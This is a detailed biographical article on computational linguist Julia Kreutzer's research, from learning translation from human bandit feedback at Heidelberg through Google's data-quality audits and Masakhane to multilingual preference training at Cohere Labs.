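# Julia Kreutzer: from machine translation at Heidelberg to multilingual language models at Cohere Labs

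## Education and doctorate at Heidelberg: teaching translation systems from human feedback

Julia Kreutzer is a computational linguist and a Senior Research Scientist at Cohere Labs, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She works on machine translation, multilingual language models and the use of human judgments to train both. She was a doctoral student and research assistant at Heidelberg University from 2016 to 2020, joined the Google Translate team in Montreal as a research scientist in 2020, and later moved to Cohere, whose lab was then called Cohere For AI.

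Kreutzer earned all her degrees in computational linguistics at Heidelberg: a BA (2011–2014), an MA (2014–2016) and a doctorate (2016–2020). Her master's thesis dealt with quality estimation, which means predicting how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. Her doctorate addressed a closely related problem. Stefan Riezler, head of Heidelberg's Statistical Natural Language Processing Group, supervised it. The second examiner was André Martins, of the translation company Unbabel and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon.

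She knew Martins from the first of her four internships, at Unbabel in Lisbon (May to October 2016), which led to a joint paper. The others were at eBay in Aachen (July to October 2017), Amazon in Berlin (March to June 2018) and Google in Montreal (May to August 2019). The data for one chapter of her dissertation came from the eBay internship. At Amazon, she and Artem Sokolov worked on how to split text into units for translation. Sokolov was also the first author of the two 2016 papers that began her doctoral research.

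### Ratings in place of reference translations

A neural translation system writes a sentence piece by piece. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the source sentence and what it has written so far. Ordinary training uses millions of source sentences paired with human translations, called reference translations, which count as the correct answers. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal weights to make the words of these references more probable.

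Reference translations have to be written by professional translators or skilled bilinguals. The big collections come from parliaments and news sites, so they are of limited help to a company that wants to translate product titles. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, Kreutzer (2020) asked whether the people who use a translation system could teach it instead. Most users could not write a good translation, but they can often tell whether one makes sense. Their ratings are cheap and plentiful but carry much less information than a reference translation, since two stars out of five do not show which word is wrong or what should replace it. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandits of a casino. A gambler learns what the chosen machine paid out, but not what the others would have paid. Similarly, the system gets a score for the one translation it produced, but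 no information about better alternatives.

Her main tool for learning from such scores was policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method in which the system samples an output from its own probabilities and then makes that output more or less likely according to the reward. The update is:

θ′ = θ + γ · (r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here θ and θ′ are the system's weights before and after the update, x is the source sentence, y is the sampled translation, and r is its reward. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable, and the learning rate γ sets the step size. The baseline b is a typical reward, in practice a running average of past rewards. Subtracting it means that only better-than-usual outputs gain probability.

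Suppose the system must translate the German word *Bank* and gives "bank" and "bench" a probability of 50 percent each. It samples "bench", and the user rates it 0.8, which is 0.3 above the average rating so far of 0.5. With a learning rate of 1 (real ones are tiny), the internal score of "bench" rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the score of "bank" falls by the same amount, and the probability of "bench" rises to about 57 percent. A rating of 0.2 would have lowered it to about 43 percent. Without the average as a baseline, the poor rating of 0.2 would still count as a positive reward and raise the probability of "bench" to about 55 percent.

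The baseline makes the updates less erratic. It does not bias learning, because the term it adds cancels out over many samples. A weakness of the method is that the system learns little once it strongly favors one translation. If it already gives "bench" 99 percent, the rating of 0.8 moves the score of "bench" by only 0.003, and the system almost never samples "bank", so it gets little feedback on whether users would prefer that translation.

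Policy gradient needs more rewards than people will supply. Kreutzer therefore also used a reward model, called a reward estimator in the doctoral papers. This second network learns from a limited set of ratings to predict the rating a person would give. Once trained, it can score any number of new translations.

### Simulated users

In the first experiments, Kreutzer adapted a French–English system trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament to news commentary and TED talks. Instead of human raters, she used a program that compared each sampled translation with a hidden reference and gave the system only a number. She measured the results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with the reference. The system's score rose from 27.2 to 31.3 on news and from 24.4 to 30.2 on TED talks. Without a baseline, the gain fell from 4.1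 to 2.9 points on news and from 5.9 to 4.2 on TED talks.

Ordinary training on references from the new domain did better still, with 33.3 and 36.2, but it also made the system forget more. On parliamentary text, the system fell from 31.8 to 27.1 after learning from news references, but only to 29.9 after learning from scores.

These scores were noise-free and plentiful. The best run on news took about 755,000 iterations over 40,000 training sentences. In 2017, Kreutzer, Sokolov and others ran a harder test, a public competition with Amazon, which was her idea. Systems translated German product descriptions sent by a server, which returned one score per translation and never sent the same sentence twice. Her neural system collected a total reward of about 237,700, compared with 222,100 for a version that did not learn and 212,700 for a variant with a baseline. The best entry, from the University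 of Maryland, reached 248,300 without learning from the rewards. That team had retrained its system on existing training data that resembled the product texts.

### Star ratings and searches at eBay

At eBay, Kreutzer had feedback from real users, in the form of 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to Spanish machine translations of 69,412 English product titles. More than half of the titles averaged the full five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, they hardly agreed with one another, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the purchase rather than the translation.

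eBay could not experiment on its customers, so it showed everyone the single translation its system ranked highest, and Kreutzer had to train the system afterwards from the log. She adapted methods that Carolin Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler had developed for an older type of translation system. With simulated scores on product titles, the simpler of two methods raised BLEU from 28.4 to 30.2. The gain disappeared when she shuffled the scores at random among the translations, so it had come from the scores. With the real star ratings, BLEU was 28.2 both before and after shuffling.

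The reward model that she trained on the star ratings was no better. Its scores for the system's translations averaged 53.9. Scrambling the word order lowered that average by 0.6 points, and deleting the translation altogether still left a score of 28.9.

Searches gave a more useful signal. When a shopper on the Spanish site types a query, eBay translates it into English, finds products and shows their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, the words it shares with the query were probably good choices. One shopper searched for *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as *cerradura* instead of the shopper's word, *candado*. Kreutzer rewarded the system for each translated word that matched the query. After the system was trained on about 160,000 pairs of queries and titles, the share of query words that appeared in the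 translated titles rose from 46 to 68 percent, and BLEU rose from 28.4 to 34.5.

However, the BLEU figure overstates the value of the feedback. When Kreutzer ignored the feedback and treated every logged translation as a correct reference, BLEU rose just as much, and the share of matching query words reached 63 percent. Keeping only the five-star translations brought no significant improvement over a random selection of the same size. Most of the gain thus came from exposure to product titles, while feedback from searches added about five percentage points in matching words.

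### Five-point ratings against pairwise preferences

The star ratings could have failed because of the raters or because of the form of the question, and the next study tested both possibilities under controlled conditions. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had university students judge 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students rated each translation from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the same translations in 400 pairs and said which one they preferred, if either. Some items came up twice, so the researchers could check whether each rater was consistent.

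The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of judgment and used it to improve a translation system. For the five-point scale, the reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. For the pairs, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two translations' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. For example, if translation A scores 1 and translation B scores 0, the predicted probability of preferring A is 73 percent.

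| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | 0.23; 0.28 after adjusting for strict and lenient raters | 0.24 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Strength of correlation between reward model and translation error rate | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The students said that comparing two translations was slightly easier than grading them, as is commonly assumed, but they did not agree with one another more often when comparing. They were more consistent with themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a group. Two similar translations with different mistakes are hard to rank, and a tie does not show whether both are good or both are bad. There is also no simple way to correct comparisons for a rater's habits, as there is to correct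 the grades of someone who never gives a five. The comparisons were also less useful for training the reward model, because each answer had to determine the scores of two translations.

It is less certain how much the ratings themselves contributed. Kreutzer and colleagues drew about four fifths of the training batches from 90,000 other translations, scored against reference translations, to keep the reward models from memorising the 800 rated ones. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on those 90,000 translations.

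Inconsistency in the students' ratings was not the main limit. The system scored 28.2 with a reward model trained on computed scores for the same 800 translations, 0.1 points more than with the one trained on the students' ratings. It reached 32.5 with an unlimited supply of exact scores, and 27.5 when trained on the students' ratings without a reward model.

### Error markings and a learner that chooses its own feedback

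Raters can also give more information by showing where the mistakes are. Kreutzer, Nathaniel Berger and Riezler had ten annotators, most of them translation students, either correct English–German translations or just mark the wrong words. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Both kinds of feedback raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.6, but a set of corrections that took no more time than the markings reached only 24.1, the same as marking words at random. Markings cannot show that a word is missing, and 60 percent of the annotators said they preferred correcting. When given the choice, however, the annotators chose marking 62 percent of the time.

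In the last experiment, Kreutzer and Riezler added a second network, the regulator, that decides for each sentence whether to request a full correction, request markings, or let the system train on its own output. The regulator's reward is the improvement in translation quality divided by the effort the feedback takes, measured in keystrokes and clicks. With a simulated teacher, full corrections raised BLEU from 24.8 to 25.6 and took 417,000 keystrokes and clicks, while the regulator reached 25.2 with 18,000. Kreutzer found that the regulator had settled on a good mixture of feedback types rather than learning to recognise difficult sentences. It behaved much like a simple rule that picks the most rewarding option three times out of four and tries another the rest of the time.

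### The dispute over reinforcement learning for translation

As the doctorate was ending, Leshem Choshen, Lior Fox, Zohar Aizenbud and Omri Abend challenged the basis of the method in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020). After ordinary training, a system concentrates its probability on very few words. Policy gradient learns only from what the system samples, and a better word may turn up only about once in ten thousand draws. Choshen and his co-authors calculated that learning would take impossibly long unless the right word was already among the most probable. They also proved that one popular variant does not maximise the expected reward. They suspected that the improvements so many researchers had reported came from training that merely sharpened the distribution further, whatever the reward. When they replaced the reward with a constant,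 which carries no information about quality, BLEU went up by a similar amount.

Samuel Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They repeated the experiments under a wider range of settings, including adaptation to a new kind of text, and varied how freely the system explored and how they scaled the rewards. Both choices affected the results considerably. A sharper output distribution did not account for the gains.

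The shuffling test at eBay bears on the same question, although it used learning from a log rather than the sampling methods that Choshen's group examined. The reward clearly mattered when it was a computed score, but not when it came from the shoppers' stars. Training on the five-star translations still raised BLEU by six points, a gain that would have been credited to the ratings if BLEU had been the only evidence. The critics were therefore right to demand such controls, even if their general conclusion went too far. Kreutzer conceded in her dissertation that ordinary supervised training on selected outputs is often as good as reinforcement learning, and that a company may well consider it safer.

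### Comparison with later RLHF, and the obstacles in practice

Kreutzer has since described her doctoral work as "RLHF before it was cool", referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known in 2022 when OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. The description fits the 2018 study, in which people judged outputs, a reward model learned from their judgments, and policy gradient tuned an already trained text generator against that model. The 2016 and 2017 experiments used the algorithm with simulated feedback instead of human judgments.

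Paul Christiano and colleagues had already used the method in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari players on human preferences. The formula for pairs in Kreutzer's 2018 study came from their work, but she was early in applying the method to translation. Later developers mostly collected comparisons, the format that did worse in her study, though they had far more of them. They also added an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model. Kreutzer had kept the system's sampling close to its best guess for much the same reason.

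A larger difference is who gives the feedback. Language-model developers paid and instructed raters, whereas Kreutzer wanted to learn from the ordinary users of a running product. In *Learning from Human Feedback* (2020), she, Riezler and Lawrence described the obstacles. Companies have huge logs of interactions, but they will not let a live system try out doubtful outputs on customers or change itself without tests, so the log holds only one output per input. Learning from it naively can go wrong, as the "bench" example suggests, because even a translation rated 0.2 has a positive reward, and the system learns to produce it more often. A baseline or a reward model helps if the ratings are reliable, which the eBay star ratings were not.

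Evaluation is also difficult. Ideally the people who gave the ratings would also judge the improved system, but that is too expensive to repeat for every version, so developers use BLEU and fixed test sets instead. If users care about something BLEU does not measure, a system can please them more without improving its BLEU score.

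## Google Translate, African languages and the quality of training data

By July 2020, a year after her internship in Montreal, Kreutzer was back in the city on the Google Translate team, according to NAVER LABS Europe's announcement of her online seminar, *Reinforcement learning with human feedback for neural machine translation* (2020). Kreutzer writes that after her doctorate she concentrated on multilinguality, language diversity and data quality, and that her long-term goal is to make language research more accessible. Much of this work concerned low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training.

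### Letting a bandit choose the training data

Training data for a translation system comes from many sources, and developers must decide how often to use each one. If they pool everything, the largest source dominates, but if they use a small source too often, the system trains repeatedly on the same few sentences. *Bandits Don't Follow Rules* (Kreutzer, Vilar and Sokolov, 2021) uses a bandit algorithm to choose between sources during training. Kreutzer's doctorate also used the bandit framing, but the reward there came from a user rather than from the system's own progress.

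The algorithm, EXP3, works in a loop. It picks a source at random according to its current probabilities, and the translation system trains on a batch from that source. A second batch, drawn from held-out text in which every source has an equal share, then shows whether the system has improved. One of the most successful rewards was the relative fall in the system's error, or loss, on this second batch:

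reward = 1 − (loss after the update) / (loss before the update)

A fall from 2.00 to 1.98 gives 0.01. The algorithm rescales the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and updates the weight w of the source it picked:

w′ = w + μ · y / π

Here y is the rescaled reward, μ is a step size, and π is the probability with which the algorithm picked the source. A higher weight makes the algorithm more likely to pick the source next time. Dividing by π compensates for the algorithm picking unlikely sources less often. A reward of 0.5 adds 5μ to the weight of a source with a probability of 10 percent, but only μ to that of a source with a probability of 50 percent.

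The bandit raised average BLEU from 39.4 to 40.6 on German–English translation of five kinds of text (medical, IT, law, the Koran and subtitles). It improved all five, which none of the four fixed sampling rules did, though the best of those rules averaged 40.4. The bandit trained mostly on law and subtitles and soon used little IT or Koran text, but translation of both still improved.

The result was weaker in the test with the most languages, about a hundred. The bandit raised average BLEU for translation into English from 28.4 to 29.5, but a fixed rule that oversamples languages with little data reached 30.2. For translation out of English, the bandit scored 20.3 and the fixed rule 22.4. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the mix of topics within each language made the rewards too noisy. The method still spares developers some trial and error.

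### Joey NMT and Masakhane

Before leaving Heidelberg, Kreutzer also helped build *Joey NMT*, a translation toolkit for beginners (Bastings, Kreutzer and Riezler, 2019). It was designed to reach 80 percent of the usual translation quality with 20 percent of the usual code. It had 2,250 lines of Python, compared with 10,287 and 11,628 for two established toolkits, and nearly twice as many comments per line. Its translation quality was almost as high, with a score of 27.4 BLEU on a standard English–German test, compared with 27.5 for the best competitor.

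The developers tested whether newcomers could understand Joey NMT's code. Eight undergraduates took a 20-hour crash course on neural translation, worked through the toolkit's tutorial on their own, and then answered 31 questions about using, configuring and changing it. Six graduate students with experience in neural translation took the same quiz. The novices averaged 66 percent in 118 minutes, and the experts 82 percent in 77 minutes. Bastings and colleagues called the novices' scores "only marginally lower", although the difference was statistically significant. The study shows that beginners can learn Joey NMT, but not whether it is easier to learn than other toolkits, because nobody took a similar quiz on those.

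Better evidence of its usefulness came from Masakhane, a grassroots network for African language technology that started in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper by the network, lists its authors in random order, with the symbol ∀ ("for all") first, to represent the whole community.

Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) explained the method in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*. Translation technology needs people who write texts, translate them, select them for datasets, build models and judge the output. All these people exist and work together for English and French, but for most African languages some are missing or have no contact with the others. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five major conferences on language processing were African.

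Masakhane therefore set no entry requirements and assigned no fixed roles. Members met weekly by video, voted on the agenda and shared their notes, so people could drop in and out. Someone who came for teaching material in their own language could learn to train a model and later help others. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped the network obtain parliamentary texts in the country's languages, and Nigerian members translated their own stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo. Within a year the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries and had published 46 benchmark systems, most of them for translation from English into 39 African languages.

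Most of these systems were trained on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses magazines, and speakers in the network showed the limits of that data. In ten days, eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations of TED talks and a COVID-19 survey. The Luo system scored 34.3 BLEU on religious text but 7.9 on TED talks when its output was compared with the corrected versions. Igbo fell from 34.9 to 11.9 on the survey, while Yoruba, with about as much training data, rose from 38.6 to 85.9. The two kinds of score are not strictly comparable, and some samples were as small as 30 sentences, but the results support Nekoto and colleagues' warning against relying on a single test set.

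Kreutzer took part in Masakhane from outside Africa. Masakhane's tutorials taught newcomers to train a model with Joey NMT on Google Colab, which runs code on Google's machines through a web browser. Members from abroad with more technical experience acted as mentors, and African members introduced them to the languages and the people who would use the translations. Kreutzer listed Masakhane as a second affiliation alongside Google and wrote papers with African researchers on Bambara, Kinyarwanda and Kirundi, among other languages. dblp, a computer science bibliography, also lists her as an editor of the proceedings of the second AfricaNLP workshop (2021) and of two workshops (2019 and 2020) on structured prediction, which deals with outputs made of interdependent parts, such as sentences. André Martins, the second examiner of her doctorate, co-edited both structured prediction volumes.

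### The audit of web-crawled text

Many Masakhane members also joined the best-known project of her Google years, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021). By 2021, anyone could download collections of web text in more than a hundred languages, and developers used them to train large multilingual models. Programs had assembled these collections by guessing the language of each page or sentence and, for translation data, by pairing sentences that seemed to match, but hardly anyone had read the results. Kreutzer and her colleagues read text from five collections. CCAligned, OSCAR and mC4 draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while WikiMatrix draws on Wikipedia and ParaCrawl on selected websites.

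The 51 volunteers looked at up to 100 random lines for each language in each collection. They marked each line as correct, as a wrong translation, as text in the wrong language, or as not language. Correct lines included short phrases and boilerplate, and volunteers were instructed to forgive translation mistakes if the meaning came through. Volunteers who did not know a language used dictionaries and searched for the sentences online.

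| Collection | Corpora audited | Correct lines, every language counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR (single language) | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 (single language) | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

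In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 the raters found nothing correct. Some of the 15 were tiny, such as CCAligned's English–Silesian corpus, which had 12 pairs. But CCAligned's corpus of English and Arabic in Latin script had 5.6 million pairs, and 96 percent of the sample from it was not language.

Data quality was especially poor for African languages, including Bambara, Fula, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Somali, Tswana and Wolof. It was also poor for small languages closely related to a large one, such as Neapolitan and North Frisian, and for languages written in a script their speakers seldom use. In mC4, much of the "Shona" was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. In JW300, 48 corpora labelled with sign-language codes contained English, Spanish or other spoken languages.

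The two averages in the table help explain why these faults had gone unnoticed. English makes up 43 percent of OSCAR, so a random sample of the whole collection looks nearly perfect. The collections' creators had also tested them mainly on larger languages. CCAligned's creators, for example, trained translation systems for only six European languages.

These figures are rough. One person rated each line, often without speaking the language. When non-speakers repeated part of the CCAligned audit, they agreed with proficient speakers 79 percent of the time on whether a line was correct. The project also favoured the smallest corpora, so the share of bad corpora is probably lower in the full collections. Neither problem can explain why a corpus had no usable text.

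Some errors are hard for a program to catch. WikiMatrix and similar collections pair sentences that look alike but state different facts. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and its Dutch "translation" names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A system that learns from such pairs may produce fluent but false translations. For 21 languages, Kreutzer's group also compared the audit's results with the performance of a translation model trained on this kind of data. Translation quality correlated more strongly with the estimated number of good sentences (0.73) than with the total number of sentences (0.66).

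When the researchers filtered the worst CCAligned corpora with a strong language classifier, the median share of correct sentences rose from 14 to 44 percent, but the filter also discarded more than three quarters of the correct sentences. It reduced the Lingala corpus from 22,000 sentence pairs to 3,000.

Kreutzer and colleagues therefore recommended that people look at the data before using or releasing it. Even someone who does not speak the language can find major faults by quickly scanning 100 lines. They advised publishers to document the quality of the data in each language and to withhold corpora that contain almost no text in the labelled language. They were concerned about "representation washing", in which a long list of supported languages gives an impression of progress that the data does not justify.

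### A thousand languages for Google Translate

Google's translation researchers soon used the audit themselves. In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) collected web text in 1,503 low-resource languages and trained a translation model on more than a thousand of them. Kreutzer was the third of 24 authors.

A classifier for 1,629 languages first labelled the language of every sentence on a page. The researchers dropped any sentence whose label disagreed with the most common label on its page, and then applied word lists and a slower, more accurate classifier. When they read the results, they still found that nearly 95 percent of the about one billion sentences labelled Moroccan Arabic mentioned casinos, gambling and the like, and that the Cree text was almost entirely "Lorem ipsum", the dummy text web designers use.

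Volunteers then audited 72 of the languages by Kreutzer's method and found a median quality score of 80 percent. This score gives partial credit for poor text and wrong dialects, so it does not measure the improvement over the older collections. Dialects close to a major language, especially varieties of Arabic, remained the weakest. The researchers distrusted some perfect scores because the crawler might have found only religious text.

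The team trained the model without translations for nearly all the new languages. The model learned to translate between English and 111 other languages while also learning to fill in missing passages in text from all the languages. The team then trained it on the model's own translations of some of that text. Of the 30 languages the team prepared for release, 24 had good enough translations to be added to Google Translate, the product's largest expansion up to then. Google Translate had previously supported Corsican, which has fewer than a million native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, which has about 51 million.

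The method typically had trouble with words that occur in similar contexts, which are hard to tell apart without translations. In one case, "tiger" became "miniature crocodile". Bapna and colleagues consulted more than 100 members of the language communities, who found faults that had not shown up in any score. For one language, the team had been using a script associated with colonial times that the region had since replaced. Kreutzer returned to auditing training data in 2026, this time for its cultural content.

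### Smaller models for languages with little data

Many speakers of low-resource languages also have limited access to computing power and mobile data. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), Orevaoghene Ahia, Kreutzer and Sara Hooker studied whether a much smaller model could serve them. Ahia was a member of Masakhane, and Hooker, then at Google, later became head of Cohere For AI.

They used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero in stages during training, while the remaining weights adjust. They trained systems from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German on JW300 and removed between 50 and 98 percent of the weights. With up to 80 percent of the weights removed, the systems kept at least 95 percent of their BLEU score. At 90 percent, BLEU fell by roughly 2 to 8 percent, but human raters saw little difference. On a six-point scale, the average rating for common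 Igbo sentences rose from 3.87 to 3.96, and for German it fell from 4.17 to 4.06.

When trained on 200,000 sentences, the pruned systems, which had 90 percent of their weights removed, did better than the full ones on text unlike the training data, such as software manuals and Wikipedia. A likely reason is that the full systems had memorised oddities of the magazines they were trained on. On German training sentences with rare words, the full system scored 62 BLEU and the pruned one 25, but on similar sentences from a random test set the pruned system was slightly ahead, with 23.1 against 22.4. With about ten times as much German training data, pruning no longer had this advantage.

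A second study, *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues, 2022), had Kreutzer as last author and dealt with recognising names of people, places and organisations rather than translation. The researchers pruned a model that covered 40 languages. Removing 50 to 70 percent of the weights outside the word embeddings, the model's numerical representations of words, slightly improved results for 26 languages, including the three with only 100 training sentences. Heavier pruning hurt the weakest languages most. The researchers had to use Wikipedia text labelled by a program, so small gains should be treated with caution.

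Average scores can also hide other damage. *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (2022) reports that compression amplified gender and semantic biases in several well-resourced languages. Neither of Kreutzer's studies had tested for this. By the time her second study appeared, Hooker had moved to Cohere For AI, where Kreutzer later joined her.

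## Cohere: preference training and safety in many languages

By February 2024, Kreutzer had joined Hooker at Cohere For AI, the affiliation she gave on two papers that month. The Logic describes the lab as a non-profit arm of Cohere that works on fundamental problems in AI, collaborates with outside researchers and releases much of its work openly. The lab was still publishing as Cohere For AI in December 2024, and Cohere later renamed it Cohere Labs. Hooker left in 2025. Marzieh Fadaee, who had joined Cohere as a senior research scientist in early 2023, succeeded her, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. Fadaee and Hooker each co-wrote most of the papers discussed below with Kreutzer. Ahmet Üstün, Arash Ahmadian and Beyza Ermis were also frequent co-authors.

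### The Aya dataset and models

A language model trained only on general text continues whatever text it receives. To make it answer requests, developers train it further on pairs of requests and good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Most of the popular datasets for this were in English. In the Aya project, 2,997 people from 110 countries spent a year writing and correcting such pairs in their own languages, producing 204,000 pairs in 65 languages.

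In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) used this dataset and several larger ones to tune a model with 13 billion parameters (internal weights) for 101 languages, 51 of them with few resources. The contributors' pairs were only about 0.1 percent of the 203 million training examples. Most of the others came from templates that turn older datasets into requests and answers. At least two reviewers read every template, and the team threw out half of the English ones and 36 percent of the rest, often because the answers were very short or ungrammatical. The team cited Kreutzer's audit of web text as a reason not to rely on a program for this review. In seven languages, human raters preferred Aya's answers 75 percent of the time to those of mT0x, a variant of the older model mT0 tuned on 101 languages.

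Kreutzer was the second-to-last of 17 authors, a position that usually goes to a senior adviser. She also co-authored the report on Aya 23, a 2024 successor that covers 23 languages spoken by about half the world's people. Aya 23 had gone through instruction tuning but not preference training, which made it a convenient starting point for experiments.

### A simpler algorithm for RLHF

Her other paper of February 2024, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024), returned to the subject of her doctorate. OpenAI and Anthropic had used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train language models against a reward model, and it had become the standard choice. *Back to Basics* argued that PPO was needlessly complicated for this purpose and that policy gradient, the method Kreutzer had used for translation, worked better. She was the fifth of eight authors.

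Plain policy gradient rewards an answer as a whole, whereas PPO treats each word, or piece of a word, as a separate decision. This requires another network, the critic, which predicts the eventual reward from the unfinished answer. Its predictions make the updates steadier, but errors in them bias the training. PPO also limits, or "clips", updates that would move the model too far from its previous version. Up to four large models must fit in memory at once: the model in training, an unchanged copy for measuring how far it has drifted, the reward model and the critic.

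These precautions suit tasks in which learning starts from random behaviour and a single bad update can do lasting damage. But a language model has already had extensive training and gives nearly all its probability to a few words at each step. Choshen's group thought this concentration would make reinforcement learning too slow, while Ahmadian and colleagues expected it to keep plain updates steady enough.

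They tested this by changing or removing parts of PPO. Its answers earned higher rewards when the algorithm relied less on the critic's predictions in place of the actual reward. Clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and training went slightly better without it. They also saw little point in treating each word as a separate decision, because the reward model scores only finished answers. A whole answer can instead count as one choice with one reward, as in the bandit setting of Kreutzer's 2017 work on translation.

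Without a critic, the algorithm needs another baseline. The running average from Kreutzer's doctorate is the same for every prompt, so on an easy prompt even a mediocre answer may beat it and gain probability. The leave-one-out method, which Wouter Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, samples k answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

advantage of answer i = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

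The advantage replaces the term (r − b) in the policy gradient update, and the algorithm averages the k updates. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The other three rewards average 0.4 for the first answer, so its advantage is 0.5. They average 0.5 for the second, giving 0.1, and 0.6 for each of the last two, giving −0.3. Training makes the first answer much more likely, the second slightly more likely, and the last two less likely. With a running average of 0.2 as the baseline, all four would have become more likely. An answer's own reward never enters its baseline, so the baseline does not bias learning. The drawback is the time it takes to generate several answers per prompt.

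Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summaries of online posts and on chatbot dialogues, using reward models trained on human preferences. They included DPO (direct preference optimisation), a popular alternative that needs neither a reward model nor new samples. DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with reference summaries, or with the answers that people had preferred in the dialogues. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, with the underlying model in brackets.

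| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Policy gradient with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

PPO's result with Llama probably exaggerates its weakness. PPO's answers in that test averaged about 16 word pieces, compared with about 60 for leave-one-out, which suggests that the PPO training had gone wrong. On summaries, policy gradient with a running average beat PPO by only three points. The study had no human judges and did not examine over-optimisation, in which a model learns to get high scores from the reward model in ways that people do not value.

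Training without a critic became common in 2025. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, which also compares several answers to the same prompt. The change cannot be credited to *Back to Basics* alone, since DeepSeek had published GRPO in the same month. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites *Back to Basics* along with newer methods that work without a critic, such as DAPO and GSPO. GSPO also measures changes in the model over whole answers rather than single words. The paper's advice to drop clipping has had less influence. DAPO and GSPO both kept a form of clipping, which is more useful when developers reuse the same samples for several updates.

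### Preference training in 23 languages

Almost all research on preference training had used English or Chinese. The Okapi project had translated English preference data into 26 languages, but its models did worse than multilingual models with no preference training. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) suspected that the translated data was the cause.

They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages of Aya 23 and collected two answers to each. For the first, Cohere's Command model answered in English and a translation system translated the answer. For the second, Command R+, a newer model with multilingual training, answered directly in the target language. Cohere's reward model then rated which answer in each pair was better. The direct answer won 91 percent of the time, so the data mostly taught models to avoid text that sounds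 translated.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 with DPO and with leave-one-out, using two answers per prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 prompts in each language. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that the trained models won and lost, averaged over all 23 languages. The rest were ties.

| Training data | DPO: wins / losses | Leave-one-out: wins / losses |
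|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts, English only | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 |
| 50,000 prompts, 5 languages | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 |
| 50,000 prompts, 23 languages | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 |
| 230,000 prompts, 23 languages | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 |

Training in five languages also improved results in the other 18, where leave-one-out won 54.9 percent of comparisons and lost 35.5 percent. When English made up only about 2,200 of the 50,000 prompts, the win rate in English rose from 47.5 to 53.0 percent with leave-one-out but fell from 52.0 to 44.5 percent with DPO.

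The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DPO because it learned only from the prepared pairs, in which the worse answer was usually a translation, while leave-one-out received scores for the model's own answers. More data did not help leave-one-out, and in the largest run quality dropped sharply after half a pass through the prompts. Dang and colleagues suspected over-optimisation, since a reward model is likely to have more weaknesses to exploit in some languages than in others.

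In the best model, preference training also raised Aya 23's win rate against Google's Gemma 1.1 from 62.1 to 69.5 percent and against Meta's Llama 3 from 66.6 to 72.4 percent.

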